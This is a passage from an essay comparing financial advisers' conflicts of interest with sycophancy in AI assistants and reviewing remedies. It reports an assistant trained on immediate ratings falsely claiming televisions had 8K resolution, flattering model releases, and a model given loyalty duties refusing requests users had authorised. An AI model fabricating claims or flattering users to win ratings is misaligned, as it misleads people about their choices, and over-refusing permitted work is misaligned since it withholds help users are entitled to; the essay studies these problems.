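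Disclosure might still help if clients used it to discount what they heard, but it can make matters worse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins, with advice from a partner who had better information. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses, but some partners earned more when the guess was too high. When these partners had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Guessers earned less than when the conflict was secret, and their partners earned more.

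A later experiment with house prices gave similar results. Some people seem to exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Disclosure can also ease people's consciences, as participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a warning.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, participants chose between two dice, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some participants had an adviser who recommended the worse die and would profit if they chose it. When the adviser's interest was secret, 52% followed the advice. When the adviser disclosed it, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less. Refusing had become awkward because it would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else, when people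 chose in private and when they had time to think.

Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these studies often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying. Real bias is seldom so obvious, and the adviser may not notice it either.

### What a disclosed reward signal would tell a user

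Some of these side effects should be weaker with an assistant. A model has no conscience that disclosure could ease, although the company's staff do. A user reading an answer alone is also more like the participants who chose in private, and most people probably don't worry about insulting software.

The greater difficulty with disclosure is that users would struggle to act on it. If an adviser says, "I earn 5% if you buy this annuity," the client knows which recommendation to doubt and in which direction it is likely to be wrong. The statement "We trained this model partly on users' ratings" applies equally to a recipe, an answer about tax and praise for a business plan, so the user can't tell which of them to doubt. Even knowing the exact weight given to ratings would help a user little, because its effect depends on the other rewards and on what the model had already learned.

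Test results would be more useful. Suppose half of users' plans are sound, and an assistant endorses 95% of the sound ones. If it also endorses 10% of the bad ones, about 90% of the plans it endorses are sound. If it endorses 60% of the bad ones when the user sounds keen, that figure falls to 61% for keen users. Few people would do this calculation, but many would understand a warning that the assistant endorses six in ten bad plans when the user sounds keen.

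Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) proposes that companies publish sycophancy tests before each release and audit their training data to find where it rewards agreement. It also proposes that they notify users who received harmful sycophantic answers and give specific examples. Users would then know which advice to reconsider, as clients do when an adviser discloses a commission. But the company would have to identify the harmful answers first, and AI graders often disagree about which answers are sycophantic.

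Published tests might work even if few users read them. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public warnings about health and safety have helped, it was usually because the organisations that had to publish them changed their behaviour. The Indian advisers also changed their behaviour, but they could easily avoid improving their advice. A company would find it harder to do the same if outsiders ran the tests and chose the questions.

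### What followed the British commission ban

Britain banned commissions on retail investments under its Retail Distribution Review, which mostly took effect at the end of 2012. In an early assessment reported by Investment Week, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found "little evidence" that the availability of advice had fallen significantly. Some clients decided advice wasn't worth the money once they saw what it cost. They may have lost valuable advice, or it may never have been worth the price.

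The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that 4.1 million adults had received financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. Satisfaction had risen from 48% to 56%. But 54% of people with at least £10,000 to invest, or 8.4 million people, had received no formal help with investment decisions. Advised clients were mostly wealthier, with an average of more than £150,000 under advice. Firms faced little competitive pressure to offer cheaper services.

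These figures can't isolate the effect of the ban, because the comparison starts more than four years after it took effect. Many people also don't want advice at any price. The most common reason consumers gave for not seeking full regulated advice, cited by 67%, was that they didn't think they needed it.

*Please advise me* (2025), a paper by a working party of actuaries, is more critical. It argues that a "huge advice gap" opened after the ban, leaving millions of people without affordable advice. Clients with modest savings may have to pay a large fee even if they buy nothing, and advisers often don't want their business. The working party would like clients to be able to pay through charges built into a product. It writes from the point of view of life insurers, who have an interest in selling such products.

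The same paper cites research on people who took professional advice between 2001 and 2006, before the ban on investment commissions. Ten years later they had gained nearly £48,000 more on average than people who took no advice. People who seek advice may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their savings, but if even part of the gain came from the advice, biased advice was better than none for many of them.

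### Training without users' ratings

A company could similarly stop using its users' ratings to train assistants. The main worry about the British ban, that people would lose access to advice, would hardly apply. Commissions paid for advice, so someone else had to pay for it once Britain banned them. Ratings don't fund an assistant, so a company that stopped training on them could still offer it to the same people at the same price. The company would lose money only if users liked the new version less.

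However, the company would lose information. If a user asks why a spreadsheet formula gives an error, they can try the suggested fix and know within a minute whether it works. A hired rater, who doesn't have the spreadsheet, can only judge whether the answer looks right. User ratings also reveal problems in unusual requests that a company would never think to send to raters.

Ratings are least informative when users cannot check the answer or have a personal stake in it, as when they ask who was to blame for a quarrel. A company could therefore keep ratings of spreadsheet advice and discard ratings of relationship advice. It would need a reliable way to sort conversations and to check whether habits learned on one subject had spread to others, as the goodbyes at Meta spread to the start of conversations.

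Removing ratings would not remove every source of sycophancy. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of it was present before preference training began. The company would also need a replacement for the ratings, which could introduce its own bias, as fees based on a client's assets did when they replaced commissions. If the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues is right, independent raters should at least be less attached to the user's plan than the user is. The same researchers see their analysis as an argument for feedback based on explicit rules or the judgement of other models. But an AI judge can reward agreement too, as the experiment with supportiveness showed.

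### Asking for a rating after the consequences

Another option is to keep users' ratings but collect them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it.

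The researchers trained one version of the assistant on ratings that customers gave at the end of the conversation. These ratings depend on what the customer expects, and the assistant can raise expectations by making things up. In one example, this version claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. As training went on, satisfaction rose while customers' outcomes got worse.

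For the other version, the rating came only after a second language model had simulated what happened following the purchase. The assistant gained nothing by exaggerating, because the simulated outcome did not depend on what it had claimed. In the same example, this version said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

The ratings used in training came from a language model playing the customer. Liang and colleagues then tested the finished assistants on 200 real people, who rated the service once before and once after learning whether their purchase met their needs. People who bought nothing received no further information.

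| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | **3.71** |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | **0.43** |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | **23%** |

The outcome score is −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet their requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If they buy a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so the highest possible score is 1.

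A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant, and might have released the other one because it scored very slightly higher. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update had the same weakness, because it measured users' reactions before most of them could know how the advice turned out.

The finance equivalent would be to pay commissions later, when it is clearer whether the product suited the client. Indian insurers did the opposite. Anagol and colleagues cite a bank where the maximum commission on a savings-linked policy fell from 35% of the premium in the first year to 7.5% in the second. An adviser therefore earned most of the commission before the client had much chance to regret the purchase.

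Hindsight is easier to simulate for a television than for life insurance. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, while the value of a savings plan depends on 25 years of returns and on whether the client keeps up the payments. The consequences of taking advice to end a marriage are harder still to simulate. A simulator that makes the same mistakes about the world as the assistant could also approve bad advice, though the assistant would have no incentive to mislead it.

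The study is also more about false claims than about agreeing with users' opinions. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. The version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667. These differences are small, but neither version was trained on the test's subjects.

### Penalties and tests before release

A company could also keep immediate ratings and deduct points when the assistant agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derived a minimal penalty of this kind, but acknowledge that it is still theoretical. Any penalty for agreement should reduce sycophancy if the detector reliably identifies agreement with false beliefs. The researchers consider it more important to test whether a company can apply a penalty without losing the other benefits of training on preferences, and they leave that experiment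 to future work.

A company can use a sycophancy test to block a release without changing its rewards. Suppose the current assistant endorses 5% of a set of bad plans, and the company will not release a new version that endorses more than 7%. If each version answers 10,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise of two points would be easy to see. At the price Bakshi and colleagues paid for answers in their audit, the whole test would cost about $40.

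The test should have separate limits for different subjects and kinds of user, because a low average can hide severe sycophancy towards a small group. The test also becomes less reliable if the company creates many versions and releases the most popular one that passes. If users reward flattery, that version may flatter them in ways the test doesn't measure.

Someone must also be willing to act on the result. OpenAI's staff had noticed the flattery before the April 2025 update, but the company released it anyway because users reacted positively. Georgetown Law proposes separating safety decisions from efforts to increase revenue, publishing who approved each release, and making sure executives' pay doesn't reward sycophancy that increases retention. The last proposal addresses an actual commission, paid to a person who can respond to it. Georgetown Law expects few companies to adopt such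 measures voluntarily, because the measures may conflict with how they make money.

### Competition between advisers

In the main Indian experiment, Anagol and colleagues found that attributing a tip to a rival adviser rather than a friend made no overall difference to the advice clients received. The exception was clients who needed term insurance but had heard that whole life was good. Advisers were about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend some term insurance to them if they attributed the tip to a rival.

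Even then, they usually recommended it in addition to whole life. The researchers suggest that an adviser could show competence by offering something the rival had not. Advisers may also have found it easier to contradict a competitor than a client's friend. The experiment tested only what advisers do when a client mentions a rival, and Anagol and colleagues warn that its results do not show what would happen if the whole industry became more competitive.

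In some markets, competition may work better than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used another experiment with coin jars to study people with a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But a reputation for honesty is valuable only if clients can eventually tell who was honest. Someone can check advice about a jar by counting the coins, but a user may never find out what would have happened if an assistant had criticised their plan instead of praising it.

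If users prefer flattery even slightly, competition could make assistants worse. Suppose two assistants each start with 100 million users. The franker one loses 5% of them every month and the more flattering one loses 4%. After a year, the franker assistant has 54 million users and the more flattering one has 61 million.

### How users reacted to less agreeable assistants

In 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT users complained first that GPT-4o was flattering and then that GPT-5 was cold, though these may have been different people. By the end, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, which suggests that most didn't need it.

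That figure probably understates how many people had liked GPT-4o, because it was no longer the default and many people never change a default. The service has around a billion users, so 0.1% is still about a million people. OpenAI doesn't seem to have treated the problem as trivial either, judging by the head of ChatGPT's message warning staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users.

GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides sycophancy, so these reactions can't show what users thought of that change alone. A warm assistant can still disagree, and some of the people who called GPT-5 cold may have missed the warmth more than the agreement. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to two equally friendly versions that differ in how often they correct people, then following both groups for several months.

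Competition is more likely to help when the buyer isn't the person being flattered, as when an employer chooses an assistant for its accounts department. The employer wants correct figures and can run its own tests. Individuals can gain some of the same detachment by choosing a candid setting before they have a particular plan to defend. When users in Chatbot Arena invited criticism of an invalid claim, voters slightly favoured the answer that corrected it.

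### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

The remaining remedy is to require loyalty directly. In the Boston audit, advisers with a fiduciary duty were less likely than brokers to reinforce clients' mistakes, though the duty may not have been the reason.

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI in August 2026, propose a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or run AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel for users. The duty would fall on the companies, because software is not a legal person and has no assets with which to pay damages. They would have to:

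- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions;
- prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that seriously harm the users' interests;
- obtain informed consent before using data from the interaction for anything besides the user's task, including model training;
- obtain the user's agreement before certain high-stakes actions.

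The proposal deals mainly with steering. It covers only what an agent does during a task on a user's behalf, so it usually wouldn't apply to an assistant that praises a bad plan in conversation. The consent requirement is the part most relevant to approval signals, since it could stop a company from training on a user's reactions without permission. But consent wouldn't make the ratings less biased, and people who love a flattering assistant might be especially willing to share theirs.

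Erickson would go further and apply the duty to conversational systems that present themselves as advisers, even if they only talk. Companies could still pursue engagement, but they would have to put the user's best interests first. This would address sycophancy directly, since an assistant might have to gently challenge a user's impulse, or change its behaviour when someone showed signs of distress, even if that person then used it less.

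A duty of loyalty would be harder to enforce against sycophancy than against kickbacks, because a court would have to decide what the user's best interests were. Instead of looking for a payment, it would need to know whether the user's plan was bad, what the assistant should have said and whether the company knew about the fault. The duty also fits poorly with honest mistakes. The Canadian advisers who bought the same expensive funds as their clients were not disloyal in any obvious way, and a duty to give competent advice would have addressed their errors more directly.

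### Feasibility and the user's freedom to choose

Erickson answers the objection that such duties are impractical by pointing out that law firms and medical practices could raise it too, yet they manage to meet their duties. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a doctor examines one patient at a time and has a recognised standard of care to follow, while a general assistant gets questions on every subject from people it knows little about. A company could more realistically promise to test its assistant and correct faults than guarantee the quality of every answer.

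In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that none accepted a fiduciary duty. The terms generally put the risk of relying on an answer on the user, even for paying subscribers. Greenwood suggests that companies could instead promise specific, testable behaviour in a contract, as some suppliers of legal software already do.

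Greenwood tested whether a model could keep such promises by giving GPT-4o mini a written list of duties and putting it through 40 consumer scenarios. An AI judge passed it in 33. In the failures that Greenwood highlights, the model refused requests that the user had authorised, which suggests that telling a model to be loyal can make it too cautious. Only two scenarios tested whether payments from sellers influenced the model. It passed both, but two scenarios are too few to show much about conflicts of interest.

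Excessive caution is a problem because people have a right to make choices others consider unwise. Erickson gives the example of someone who asks for the best vape. An assistant could explain the risks and still answer the question, as a good adviser would. Erickson suggests considering how severe, likely and immediate a harm is, and whether it affects other people, but doesn't claim that these factors settle every case.

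Correcting sycophancy is often easier to reconcile with a user's freedom, because the assistant doesn't have to refuse the request. It can tell a user who wants to put all their savings into one share that the plan is risky, and the user can still go ahead. Cases where someone has asked not to hear criticism are more difficult. A person grieving for a parent may reasonably want comfort rather than an assessment of how they handled the funeral.

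### The law in 2026

In August 2026 the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI agents, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. Senator Mark Warner had published a discussion draft in June that would make providers register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, and would forbid agents from benefiting their provider in ways that harm the user. Most state laws on AI covered narrow subjects, such as deepfakes and disclosures by chatbots. Colorado had passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with one focused on transparency.

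The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its 2024 cases against AI companies were about exaggerated marketing, such as claims about an "AI lawyer", not the incentives behind a model's answers. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC's more recent cases against manipulative website design could offer a precedent. State officials have also put pressure on companies. Georgetown Law notes that 44 attorneys general wrote to AI executives in 2025 about chatbots' harm to children. The subpoenas to OpenAI over sycophancy and retention followed in 2026.

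The European Union's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their intended use. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that this leaves gaps when a general-purpose agent causes harm outside the listed categories, for example by favouring products whose sellers pay its operator. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids certain large platforms from favouring their own products. That addresses steering users towards products, but an assistant can flatter users without favouring any product.

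Legal scholars disagree about whether a duty of loyalty needs new legislation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think it does, because courts normally recognise an agency relationship only when the principal directly controls the agent's actions. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), argues that courts can already impose fiduciary duties case by case. Courts would look at how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself and how users rely on it. Marks would not let companies escape the duty through standard terms of service.

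An earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" never became established in law. Marks attributes this to platforms lacking a defined purpose and users not really entrusting decisions to them. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which invites that kind of trust. The duty of loyalty that Marks proposes would forbid companies from taking kickbacks and from exploiting users' emotional reliance. A company that knowingly trained a companion chatbot to keep lonely people talking could therefore breach that duty without selling them anything.
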